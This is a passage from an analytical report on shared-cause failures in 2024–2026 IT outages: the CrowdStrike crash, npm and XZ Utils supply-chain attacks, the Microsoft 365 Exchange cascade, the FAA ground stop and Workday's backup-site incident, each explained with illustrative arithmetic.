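Moving security software out of the kernel has taken longer. On 17 November 2026, more than two years after the crash, Microsoft released a Windows 11 platform that lets security products watch and block activity while running as ordinary programs. Microsoft's *What's next* lists eight suppliers that plan to adopt it. Bitdefender and Sophos expect their first products this year, and CrowdStrike expects Falcon to follow in the first quarter of 2027.

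CrowdStrike does not describe this as leaving the kernel. In 2025 it argued that kernel access remained critical because attackers operate there too. In Microsoft's announcement, CrowdStrike's technology chief described the platform as a way to "augment" kernel protection. If Falcon keeps its driver, a defect in it could still crash the computer, though the length check, staged releases and automatic recovery make a repeat of July 2024 less likely.

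The new platform also creates a shared component, a Microsoft interface that eight competing products will rely on. A fault there could affect even customers who had carefully bought from two suppliers, so they will be less protected than they appear. Microsoft has built in recovery for faults during startup, and a fault outside the kernel should do less damage, so the change is probably still worthwhile.

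### Is it worth running different software?

Security researchers use the farming term "monoculture" for a population of systems that run the same software and so share its weaknesses. Geer writes in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the term in this field, in 1997.

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known argument for variety in computer systems in *CyberInsecurity*. They accepted that duplicate equipment is a cheap protection against random faults, but argued that only variety, "more than one kind of computer or device", protects against an attack that spreads from machine to machine. At the time, Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States, and worms such as Slammer had just spread rapidly among machines running the same software.

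They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted regulators to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems, so that customers could leave. A trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft published the report, though it said the writers had reached their conclusions independently.

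One of the seven writers, Bruce Schneier, later had second thoughts, and gave three reasons in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). First, computers that run the same software still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates, which is why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and one system secured by experts is safer than two set up less well by ordinary administrators. Third, two systems are little better than one. Potatoes in South America survive blight because farmers grow hundreds of varieties, but no company can run hundreds of operating systems. Schneier still thought monoculture was dangerous, but he thought it was more important to look after existing systems.

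Macs and Linux computers were unaffected by the CrowdStrike crash, as Geer and colleagues would have predicted. But the varied settings that Schneier pointed to gave little protection, because a firewall that stops a worm lets a trusted supplier's update through.

The crux is whether the worry is a break-in or an outage. Schneier argues that a mixed network is only as secure as its weakest part, since an attacker can choose which system to attack. Suppose each of two products has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, independently of the other:

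| | One product everywhere | Two products, half the machines each |
|---|---|---|
| Some machines fail | 2 per cent | about 4 per cent |
| All machines fail | 2 per cent | 0.04 per cent |

For a company guarding secrets, a break-in anywhere may be as bad as a break-in everywhere, so the single product is the better choice. For a hospital that has to stay open, the second row matters more, and two products are fifty times better. That holds only if half the machines can carry the essential work and the two products are independent. Their independence is often doubtful, because rival companies build their software from many of the same parts.

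### The packages underneath

Most modern programs contain a lot of code that their developers did not write. Developers download this code as packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each package may depend on others, which may have their own dependencies, and build systems often fetch new versions automatically. A registry therefore distributes updates, as CrowdStrike does, but anyone can publish to it and it reaches far more companies. Developers who build AI systems use the same registries.

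Volunteers maintain many of these packages. XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in almost every version of Linux, depended for years largely on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. When users complained about slow progress in 2022, Collin replied that it was a hobby project and that health problems had limited the work. A helpful contributor using the name Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work and gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a back door that could have let its creators into many servers.

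Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door by chance while investigating why logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He announced it on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux. It had not reached their main stable versions, which take new software more slowly, so the projects' ordinary caution had the effect of a staged rollout.

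In September 2025 an attacker used a fake email to take over one npm maintainer's account and published malicious versions of 18 packages whose combined downloads exceeded two billion a week. The code tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. Other developers noticed quickly, and the malicious versions were available for only about two hours. About a week later a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to infect more than 500 packages those developers maintained. A second wave followed in November. GitHub, which owns npm, responded by tightening its publishing rules, including by shortening the life of the credentials that let software publish automatically.

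Concentration in the registries is easy to miss because npm has an enormous number of packages and maintainers. In *Small World with High Risks* (2019), Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues mapped the dependencies between npm packages. Installing an average package meant relying on 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. An attacker could have put malicious code into most packages through a very small number of maintainer accounts. An HHI based on package ownership would be close to zero and would not reflect this dependence on a few accounts.

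The package registries provide evidence of change over time, which the CrowdStrike record lacks. Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2019) compared the histories of seven registries, including npm, and found that the number of packages a typical project relied on indirectly was high and growing. Each new dependency saved a developer from rewriting existing code, so the growth fits the pattern of drift into fragility through sensible decisions. Both studies predate the recent attacks and the new publishing rules, and neither measures how often dependencies fail.

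### Patching quickly and releasing slowly

The usual advice to install security fixes at once has long conflicted with the advice to release changes slowly. Geer and colleagues counted 39 mandatory Microsoft patches in the first eight and a half months of 2003, about one every six days, and thought that few users could keep up. They also argued that in a sufficiently complex system each repair is likely to introduce a new flaw. Operators of critical infrastructure therefore put off patching until they had tested the fix, which was reasonable but left their systems exposed in the meantime. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch that would have stopped it had been available for six months.

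AI has increased the pressure to patch software. Frontier models have found thousands of vulnerabilities in recent months, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). The article followed failures at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and United Airlines in a single week of November. The US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out cyberattacks and said that officials attributed the failures to companies patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale". Prince Kohli, who runs a software-testing company, said that firms were deploying fixes without fully understanding the effects on connected systems.

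The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The aviation regulator's trouble began with a router, and one of Microsoft's two bugs was three months old. Nobody has published a count of failed patches for 2025 and 2026 that would show whether the failure rate has risen or only the volume. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage is a clearer example because it began with an urgent security change.

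More patches would by themselves make matters worse. If a company installs five patches a month on all its machines at once, and one patch in 500 crashes them, it can expect a total outage about every eight years. With 50 equally reliable patches a month, it can expect one about every ten months. If the company first tries each patch on 1 per cent of its machines for a day, a bad one crashes only those machines. But at 50 patches a month, the other 99 per cent will usually have one or two known flaws still open, whereas at five a month they would have one open about a sixth of the time. Attackers can also use AI to turn a published fix into an attack on machines that lack it, which makes each day of waiting more dangerous.

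How long to wait before installing an update depends on how quickly the likely faults show up. An hour would probably have exposed the CrowdStrike file, and a day would have kept out the September 2025 npm packages. For this reason, some package tools now let developers refuse any release younger than a set number of days. No practical delay would have exposed the mismatch in version 7.11, and a week would not have been enough for XZ Utils. A short wait therefore provides most of the benefit and adds the least exposure to attack.

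Waiting also works only if someone else finds the bad versions in the meantime. If every company held back new packages for three days, the companies that now find bad versions by installing them would find them three days later. Security firms can still catch some by scanning new releases without running them on real systems, and suppliers can catch some by testing updates on their own computers, as CrowdStrike did with its sensor but not with its content files.

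## Microsoft 365, November 2026: automatic failover that spread the fault

Exchange Online, the email service in the Microsoft 365 subscription, failed around the world on 12 November 2026 and stayed down for most of a day. Like the CrowdStrike outage, it began with a faulty software change, but this change had run on Microsoft's servers for more than three months without causing problems. Automatic failover then spread the failure by moving work from broken servers to healthy ones until those broke too.

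The outage affected 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that it disrupted governments from Australia and Japan to the United States, as well as trading firms and airline communications. Jason Henderson, the Microsoft executive in charge of the service's core, told staff that the outage had disrupted customers more than any earlier incident in Exchange Online's history.

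Microsoft's explanation changed over the following week. On 13 November it blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade, which a recent network change had exposed, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft 365 Recovery Continues as Company Monitors Email Backlog* (2026). A preliminary report on 15 November traced the outage to a July update. Microsoft's (2026) final report replaced that version on 20 November. It identifies one software defect, not the two described in some earlier accounts, and three operating conditions that triggered it.

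### A fix that made large servers seize up

Users' connections to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services pass through a layer of gateway servers. In July, Microsoft deployed a Windows fix built only for these servers. The fix caused lock contention in an internal Windows process. A lock lets only one task at a time change a piece of shared data. Contention occurs when so many tasks are waiting for a lock that the wait becomes the main limit on the server's speed.

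This defect gets worse on bigger machines. As a hypothetical example, if every request holds the lock for 10 microseconds, at most 100,000 requests a second can get through it. A test machine with 16 processor cores, each able to handle 5,000 requests a second, runs out of processing power at 80,000 and never reaches the lock's limit. A newer server with 64 cores could otherwise handle 320,000, but the lock still limits it to 100,000. Beyond that point requests pile up, using memory and processor time until the server stops responding.

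The fix passed Microsoft's load tests, but those tests used less powerful machines with fewer cores, and their traffic differed from real traffic, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Anyone extrapolating from such tests would have overestimated how much load the newest servers could handle, by more than three times in the invented example.

### Three ordinary conditions

The defect stayed latent until three conditions coincided. Microsoft lists them as reduced capacity, a shift of Teams traffic onto the gateways that Exchange Online used, and the daily peak in North American traffic. Microsoft says the combination would have been within normal operating limits without the defect.

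The preliminary report attributes the reduced capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, which had put nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's server capacity out of service. The final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The difference matters for judging Microsoft's practices, because planned maintenance means someone had decided that the gateway could spare those servers, whereas a fault would have been bad luck.

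Teams and Exchange Online normally used different gateways. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams failed over to Exchange Online's gateway, a move Office Watch describes as routine and automatic. It was evening in the United States, so the servers did not face the combined load at peak American hours until the next day.

Conditions that are harmless separately can overload a server together, as more invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the load on each server is 1 at an ordinary peak with every server running, Teams adds a quarter, and the defect locks up a server at a load of 1.4.

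- Teams traffic alone brings the load to 1.25.
- Losing 14 per cent of servers alone brings it to 1.16.
- With both, it is 1.25 ÷ 0.86, or 1.45, which is over the limit.

A healthy server that could carry a load of 2 would have coped easily, so the gateway's engineers believed they had enough spare machines. Since July, though, each machine had been able to handle less than they thought.

Three months without an incident was weak evidence against such a defect. If capacity is that low on one working day in 20, and Teams is independently on the shared gateway on one in 20, the two coincide on about one working day in 400. The chance of no coincidence in the roughly 80 working days from late July to mid-November would be about 80 per cent.

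### How the failure ran away

If a fraction f of the gateway servers is lost and failover spreads their traffic over the rest, each survivor carries 1/(1 − f) times its normal load:

| Servers out of service | Load on each remaining server | The same, with 68 per cent more connection attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 14 per cent | 1.16 | 2.0 |
| 50 per cent | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 80 per cent | 5.0 | 8.4 |

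The last column accounts for users' devices retrying when they get no answer. Attempts peaked at 68 per cent above normal during the outage, though the peak may not have come when the fewest servers were running.

Whether a few failures turn into a collapse depends on how sensitive the remaining servers are to extra load. Losing 1 per cent of the running servers adds about 1 per cent to the load on the rest. The failure dies out if that extra load locks up less than another 1 per cent of them, and grows if it locks up more. If each round of losses is half the size of the one before, an initial loss of 1 per cent ends at about 2 per cent. If each round is 1.2 times the size of the one before, the same initial loss grows to more than a quarter of the servers after ten further rounds. The servers also become more sensitive as the load approaches their limit, so a failure that starts slowly can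 suddenly accelerate.

On 12 November, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers stopped responding within two hours, according to Microsoft. The servers could cover for one another when a disk or power supply broke, but they shared the July code, and failover added the load that triggered the fault in it. The outage was therefore a common-cause failure that spread as a cascading failure.

Kelly Yeh, who runs a company that sells Microsoft services, said in Millward's *Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) that failover should have protected customers during a prime business period. Failover with a limit might have done so. In the invented example, the servers were only about 4 per cent over capacity, so a gateway that turned away one request in 25 could have kept handling the rest. But engineers need to know how much a server can carry to set such a limit, and the tests on smaller machines had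 misled them about that.

Microsoft also partitions its network to keep faults within one region. Charles Lamanna, the executive who published an abridged account, acknowledged that these partitions "did not stop the cascading failure". Teams, SharePoint and the file storage service OneDrive moved off the failing gateway to other routes. Exchange Online, the email service, could not "for scale reasons", so customers could reach its many servers through only one kind of gateway.

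### The collapse seen from outside

The network-monitoring company Kentik, which belongs to Infoblox, collects traffic data from many broadband providers. It links the names that subscribers look up in DNS to the traffic that follows, which allows it to separate Exchange Online from other Microsoft services. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) used this data to reconstruct the outage without relying on Microsoft's own measurements:

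| | Microsoft | Kentik |
|---|---|---|
| Start, 12 November | 16:20 UTC | 17:35 UTC |
| Recovery, 13 November | Impact ended at 16:10 UTC | Traffic began returning at about 11:20 UTC |
| Duration | 23 hours 50 minutes | Nearly 18 hours |
| Depth | Over 80 per cent of gateway servers unresponsive | Exchange traffic down 84 per cent after an hour |

Microsoft's account gives a later end than Kentik's because it counts until the last affected users were back, while Kentik's figure marks the first big wave. Redmond (2026), who writes for Microsoft 365 administrators, describes the outage as a customer in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*. Redmond began receiving email again at around 10:00 on the Friday, after losing nearly 18 hours. Microsoft's official duration was just over six hours longer.

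The 75-minute gap at the start may have arisen because servers began locking up at 16:20 but the others absorbed their traffic, so the total hardly changed until failures began to spread quickly. This would fit the arithmetic of a slow start and a sudden acceleration, as well as Microsoft's statement that the servers took up to two hours to fail. However, neither source describes what happened in those 75 minutes, and the first problems may have been too small for Kentik to detect.

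According to Infoblox, traffic collapsed first in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 and 17:34. Eight minutes later, Exchange traffic had collapsed across most of North America. By 17:52 it had also collapsed in India, Brazil and London, followed by Singapore, Mexico and the American west coast. The collapse reached 32 locations in all.

The order of the failures supports Microsoft's explanation that redirected traffic spread the fault. When traffic collapsed in India and Singapore, it was nearly 11:30 p.m. in India and about 2 a.m. in Singapore, so local users were very unlikely to have overloaded the servers. The extra load probably came from the Americas, where it was the middle of the working day. Failover between distant regions is useful when one of them loses power, but here it let peak traffic from the Americas bring down servers that were otherwise nearly idle.

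In Kentik's data, traffic to Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive followed its normal daily pattern, yet Microsoft's final report lists all three among 14 affected services, along with the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. These accounts can both be right because, according to Office Watch, the problems in these other services were mostly in features that rely on Exchange Online, and they would barely show in total traffic. According to CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, Microsoft's network stayed reachable throughout, unlike Facebook's in the 2021 outage, but the servers behind it failed to answer.

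### Why recovery took most of a day

Engineers started rolling out the repair at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the official start. They could quickly undo a recent change by returning to the previous version (rollback), halting a staged release, or switching off the new code with a feature flag. Lamanna said that none of these methods could quickly reverse a defect that was several months old. Later changes had presumably built on the July version, so going back to the June one would have removed them too. The engineers instead had to write an update that restored the old behaviour of the faulty code.

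Engineers also had to work out what was wrong. *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats while the diagnostic data they needed was scattered across separate internal systems. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, compared their situation to a "fog of war". The engineers were using Teams to organise the repair, so they were fortunate that it could leave the gateway.

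Restarting servers did not help for long, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Engineers call this a retry storm, in which programs that get no response keep resending their requests and the extra traffic prevents the service from recovering. Outlook and mobile phones retried automatically, so requests kept coming even if users had given up. Kentik found that attempted connections rose to as much as 68 per cent above the expected level within an hour, while responses fell to about 27 per cent of the expected level.

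The invented numbers show why a service that ran well in the morning could not restart in the afternoon. With a lock-up point of 1.4 and demand of 1.68, Microsoft would have needed 1.2 times as many servers as it owned (1.68 ÷ 1.4), all starting at the same moment. This estimate is slightly too high, because a failed attempt may take less work than a successful one. But it shows that the same machines can have two stable states, one where they keep up with demand and one where they never catch up.

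Infoblox calls the outage a metastable failure, researchers' term for an outage that sustains itself after its original cause has gone. Some of the evidence fits, since most locations stayed down even after connection attempts eased overnight. But the defect was still there, and traffic returned only after engineers had begun to remove it. The data are not enough to separate the effect of the retries from that of the faulty code.

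A retry storm also changes how engineers have to release a repair. In a normal staged rollout, they would fix 1 per cent of the servers first and wait. During this outage, those few servers would have received the whole world's waiting email traffic and probably failed, even if the repair was perfect. If a repaired server could carry 2.5 times its normal load, about two-thirds of a region's servers would have to return together to meet demand of 1.68 times normal. Microsoft therefore applied the fix to "large quantities of infrastructure at a time", in some cases over half a region. This was sensible, but a mistake in the repair would have reached far more servers than usual before anyone noticed.

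Service recovered first in Asia Pacific, then in Europe. Webmail was working normally worldwide by 14:17 UTC. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 on 14 November, after clearing the backlog of messages, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft had given incoming email extra time to arrive, so customers got those messages late but did not lose them.

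### What had built up over time

According to Microsoft's reports, the margin shrank with the gateway fix in July, the reduced capacity about a day before the outage, and the Teams move about 15 hours before it. Each change looked reasonable, and together they resemble Rasmussen's ferry, where separate groups acted within their own limits and nobody tracked the combined effect. But Microsoft lost this margin in less than four months, most of it in one step in July. If Microsoft had found the defect in October, the gateway would have been about as safe as it was in June.

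The mismatch between the test machines and the newer servers is a better candidate for drift. A company replaces its servers every few years, usually with machines that have more cores. If the test laboratory is not upgraded too, its results become less reliable with each purchase, even though nobody changes the tests. But the tests may never have matched the live servers, and Microsoft's account gives no date for when the mismatch began.

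The record is similarly unclear about how Exchange Online came to depend on one gateway. The phrase "for scale reasons" suggests that the alternative routes are too small to carry the service's email worldwide. They may once have been big enough, in which case growth used up the backup capacity, as in the example of two data lines that each become 70 per cent full. Or Exchange Online may never have had another route. Finding out would require several years of data on the service's traffic and the other gateways' capacity. It is also unclear whether the partitions could ever have contained a failure of this kind.

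Microsoft does publish one figure for successive periods, its quarterly uptime. For the first quarter of 2026 it was 99.526 per cent, the lowest ever, according to *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low*. That is equivalent to about ten hours with every service down for everyone. A single outage in January probably accounts for much of that downtime. TechRadar's *Major Microsoft 365 outage left users without access to emails and files* traced it to part of the North American infrastructure and reported that engineers spent hours rebalancing traffic before fixing it about 12 hours after it began. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* (2026) lists several smaller incidents the same month, though Microsoft attributed one of them to another company's network.

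Two long outages in one year are a bad sign, and both involved trouble with redirecting traffic. The uptime figure is consistent with a decline in resilience but is not good evidence for one. It counts failures without measuring how much safety margin remains, and one bad day can determine a quarter's result. It also covers all Microsoft 365 services worldwide, so it doesn't isolate the gateway's performance.

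### Code Red

Microsoft responded with an internal programme called Code Red, which puts work on the outage ahead of everything else. Lamanna told staff that the outage amounted to "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Spread over ten years, the outage's 23 hours and 50 minutes come to less than two and a half hours a year. *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) reports that the company now aims to resolve any worldwide incident within an hour, contain failures faster and give engineers a clearer view of what is happening.

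An hour would be a huge improvement on November, but it would not have kept the failure local, because Exchange traffic collapsed worldwide within about 20 minutes. Containing it would have required working partitions, a limit on how much load failover can pass on, or a second route for Exchange Online. The second route is the most thorough remedy and probably the most expensive, because it would need enough capacity for all the email it might suddenly receive. Load tests on the same hardware as the live servers would be much cheaper and would have had a good chance of catching this defect in July.

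Microsoft also plans to use more AI agents to help engineers diagnose failures and search their data. The data was so scattered in November that this could save hours. But the outage also disrupted Copilot, so the agents would need to run on systems that do not depend on the gateway or Exchange Online. Otherwise they could be unavailable during the kind of incident they are meant for, as the Cloudflare login page was when customers needed it in November 2025.

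The promised repairs run into 2027, and 365Fanatic notes that some have no date yet. Cloudflare's comparable programme took about four months and caused an outage.

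## US air traffic control and Workday, November 2026: trouble from mixed equipment and backup systems

To guard against shared weaknesses, engineers usually use more than one kind of equipment and keep a backup. On Friday 13 November 2026, a few hours after Exchange Online recovered, each of these measures played a part in another large outage.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, a telecommunications fault disrupted 17 of the 22 en route centres, which guide aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). At 5:15 p.m., Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, took its service offline because part of its backup site had connected to live databases.

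### One network behind every centre

The FAA's centres, radars and radio sites exchange voice and data over a single network. L3Harris, a defence and technology contractor, owns it and has run it since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). Parts of the network date from the 1980s and use time-division multiplexing, a telephone technique that gives each connection fixed time slots on a line. Newer networks split data into packets that share the line.

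The FAA is moving sites from copper to fibre. It is also replacing about 2,000 old Cisco routers, which direct data between lines, with Juniper equipment. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that the agency has finished 3,700 copper-to-fibre conversions and has 1,500 left.

The system had redundancy at two levels. The radio site at El Dorado, Arkansas, where the trouble began, had a primary fibre line and a backup copper line. The centres are far apart, and if one closes, its neighbours can take over, as they did for about two weeks after a fire at the Chicago centre in 2014. These backups protect against losing one line or one building, but not against a fault that the network carries to many centres at once.

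### How the flood started

Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, described the sequence to a House subcommittee on 1 December. Newsday's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) carries the testimony:

1. In October, L3Harris technicians tried to install a new device at El Dorado and failed.
2. They returned on 13 November. The device still would not configure properly, because the primary fibre line had a fault that nobody had found.
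3. A technician who did not know about the fault "forced it through".
4. This set off a flood of signalling on the backup copper line, which spread through the network and reached the en route centres as unstable voice and data.

The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, a light load for modern equipment, but it destabilised the old time-division gear. The agency traced the trouble to El Dorado and to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

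The backup line seems to have made things worse. If the site had had only its faulty fibre line, the new device might have failed to connect, and the FAA would have lost just one radio site. No official has confirmed this inference from Bedford's account.

The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them. The Straits Times reported that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days. The stop was a precaution that put the system in a safe state. Unlike a hospital's record system, air traffic control can hold off most of its demand by keeping planes on the ground until the fault has gone.

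### Three accounts of the cause

L3Harris (2026) said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent change of one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. It has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change but has not named the company.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, disputes this. It told Burke that its device is a bridge between old circuits and packet networks, not a router, and that it "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail". HPE also said it does not make the router that needs the software change, which suggests the router is the older Cisco equipment. L3Harris would not say whose router it was, and Cisco did not comment.

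The FAA had earlier said the flooding began in Juniper devices. By 1 December Bedford was blaming "a bad installation and a bad configuration", which he said had exposed a design flaw that appeared only when three elements combined. My guess is that the three were a faulty line, a badly configured device and older routers that mishandled the result. If so, each party has blamed an element for which someone else is mostly responsible.

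Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate subcommittee the next day that L3Harris had monitored the network poorly and had misconfigured the router, which created a data loop. Duffy accepted that the FAA's oversight had been too weak, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Soon afterwards the department asked its inspector general to investigate the company's testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs.

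### Age, one contractor or mixed equipment

Bedford called the network "patchwork" and "archaic", and its age explains why such a modest flood did so much damage, but not why the flood happened that afternoon. The old equipment had been working until someone began to replace part of it. Blaming age also suits officials who are asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. Copper lines have become harder to maintain, but nobody has published figures showing that the network tolerated floods better ten years ago.

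Dependence on one contractor better explains how long the stop lasted than what caused it. L3Harris installed the device, ran the network and was responsible for noticing the flood, and Duffy said its technicians at the Arkansas site lacked the means to monitor for problems. But the dependence dates back to at least 2009, when, Hanson notes, a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became L3Harris, caused an outage that delayed 820 flights. The record shows that this weakness has lasted at least 17 years, but not that it has grown.

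The lack of separation in the network mattered more than the number of contractors. A second contractor would not necessarily have helped, because a flood could still have spread between the two companies' halves of a connected network. A single company running two separate networks could have contained the flood.

Mixed equipment is the explanation closest to the trigger, and both the L3Harris account and Bedford's "design flaw" depend on it. The main evidence against it is that the FAA had installed 68 similar Juniper devices without trouble. That evidence is limited, because even if one installation in 70 caused a flood, the chance of 68 trouble-free ones in a row would be about 38 per cent. As with CrowdStrike's earlier releases, the successes are little evidence of what would happen under a combination of conditions that had not yet come up.

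All three explanations can be partly true. The new equipment probably started the flood, the old equipment could not withstand it, and poor monitoring let it continue.

### Why diversity costs more in a network

The CrowdStrike crash strengthened the case for running different software, but that case assumes that either product can do the work alone. In the FAA's network, a message might have to pass through both old and new equipment. Independent alternatives rarely fail together, but if a message needs two devices that each fail once in a thousand uses, delivery fails about twice in a thousand, and any incompatibility between the devices adds to that.

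Mixing equipment also increases the number of combinations that engineers have to test. A network with one type of router on one type of line has one combination. With two types of router there are three pairings (old with old, old with new, and new with new). If each pairing can run on copper, on fibre, or on fibre with a copper backup, there are nine combinations. L3Harris said it had done years of testing and qualification, but that work did not catch the combination that caused the failure.

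The FAA's mixture of equipment resulted from gradual replacement, not a decision about safety. The ground stop is therefore a poor test of deliberate diversity, in which two complete networks from different makers would run side by side. Running both would require two sets of spare parts and staff who know both systems, and Duffy told senators that people with the necessary skills were already hard to find.

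Replacing all the equipment at once would avoid mixing old and new, but a fault in the new equipment could then affect every site. In a gradual conversion, the compatibility risk is greatest near the middle. If sites connect to one another at random, half of all links join old equipment to new when the work is half done. The fibre conversion is roughly 71 per cent done, and at that stage about 41 per cent of links would be mixed. The risk falls as the work nears completion, so the mixture is a temporary hazard and not a case of drift, provided the work is finished.

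The FAA stopped installing Juniper devices on 17 November (ABC News, *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop*, 2026). On more than 60 other Juniper devices, it also switched off the function that had caused the flooding. Pausing was reasonable while the cause was unknown, but a long pause would leave the network with mixed equipment. Duffy told senators that "this particular incident will not happen again". That is plausible for this fault, but Bedford said the agency was still searching the network for other design problems.

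### Workday's backup site

Workday's status page requires a login, so its explanation reached the public through customers. Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) reports that Washington University in St. Louis passed on a notice in which Workday said it had been validating weekly maintenance on its disaster recovery site, the backup for a failed data centre. Services there "unexpectedly connected to Production databases", meaning the live ones, and left data in an inconsistent state. Workday then put every customer's system in its WD1 data centre into maintenance. A spokesperson later said the disruption had affected two data centres, and ruled out a cyberattack.

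Workday was offline for nearly 18 hours, until about 11 a.m. on Saturday. During that time employees could not clock in, see their pay or request time off. *Software company with thousands of Fortune 500 clients joins Microsoft* (McGreevy, 2026) names Walmart, Target and Netflix among the customers affected. Reports that the outage hit 11,500 companies appear to count all of Workday's customers, and Workday has not said how many lost service.

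A backup site can damage the system it protects because it has to resemble that system. To take over, it needs the same software, recent copies of the data, and permission to act for real customers. It also needs a connection to the main site to keep its copies up to date. During a test, all of this must be in place without touching live data, and one wrong address or permission can let the test reach that data.

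Suppose an employee's live record shows 32 hours worked this week, and both the live system and a program at the backup site read that figure. The employee clocks out after an eight-hour shift, and the live system changes the record to 40. The backup program, which still has the old figure, then overwrites the 40 with 32, and the employee loses a day's pay. Each program would have worked correctly if it alone controlled the record. Workday has not said that this happened, but it is a common way for data to become inconsistent when two programs write to the same record.

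Switching to the backup does not fix this kind of fault, because the bad records are copied to the second site too. Workday's decision to take its customers offline was probably the safe choice, because stopping all access keeps the damage from growing while engineers work out which records are right.

Earlier incidents show why the backup exists. On 24 August 2026, customers had intermittent trouble reaching the same data centre. Workday prepared to switch to its recovery site while engineers tried to repair the fault in place, according to *Resolved* (2026), an alert for users at Nevada's public universities. In November 2023, a power failure hit Workday's data centre in Portland, and trouble with the backup power prolonged the outage, according to WSU's *Understanding the 11/2 Workday outage*. Leaving backups untested risks another outage like Portland's, but testing them requires bringing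 the backup close to live data.

The record does not establish drift. The maintenance was weekly, so similar checks had presumably run many times without harm. Either someone had recently made a change or a rare condition had arisen, and Workday has not published enough to tell which. Workday's notice does not explain how the company will keep future checks away from live data, and Digital Matters advised customers to ask.

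### Sagan's problem with redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave a general account of how extra safeguards can backfire in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan argued that more guards could make the plants less secure, for three reasons:

- Each addition can bring a new common-cause failure. An extra guard may turn out to be working for the attackers, and an insider can disable protection that would have stopped an outsider.
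- People who know that others are also watching may take less care themselves.
- Managers who believe that a system is well protected may run it closer to its limits.

Sagan argued only that redundancy's drawbacks should be weighed against its benefits, not that redundancy usually fails. For example, suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and each engine stops on one flight in a thousand, independently of the others. Adding a third engine to a two-engine aircraft cuts the chance of losing all power from one in a million to one in a billion. But if each engine can also burst and destroy the aircraft, a third engine adds to that risk. It makes the aircraft safer only if each engine bursts on fewer than about one in a million flights.

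Workday is a clear example of the first problem, because its outage could not have happened without a recovery site. The backup copper line at El Dorado is probably another.

The evidence that people relied on one another is weaker. The FAA left the monitoring to L3Harris, and neither caught the flood quickly. Senator Tammy Duckworth told Duffy that the agency should supervise its contractors "every step of the way". But Duffy attributed the poor oversight partly to a shortage of specialists. Sagan's mechanism requires that people relax because someone else is watching, and neither hearing produced evidence of that.

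Neither case shows that having a backup led people to take more risks. Forcing through an installation on a Friday afternoon is not evidence of misplaced trust in the backup line, because the technician did not know that the main line was faulty. Nothing in Workday's notice suggests that its engineers took chances because they had a recovery site. A record of managers citing a backup as their reason for accepting a risk would be better evidence.

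### Backups that work are rarely news

Lists of incidents overstate the harm backups do, because reporters rarely cover a failover that works. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists the failures at Microsoft, Workday, the FAA, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Apple between 12 and 17 November. No comparable list exists of the services that switched to a backup that week without their customers noticing. L3Harris likewise says it has moved thousands of sites and connections to fibre "largely without service interruption".

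As a rough calculation, suppose a company would lose its main data centre once in 50 years and need 30 days to rebuild without a recovery site. It would lose an average of 14.4 hours of service a year. If a recovery site prevents nearly all of this loss but causes an 18-hour outage once every ten years, it adds 1.8 hours of lost service a year and prevents about eight times as much. It would do more harm than good only if it caused such an outage almost every year.

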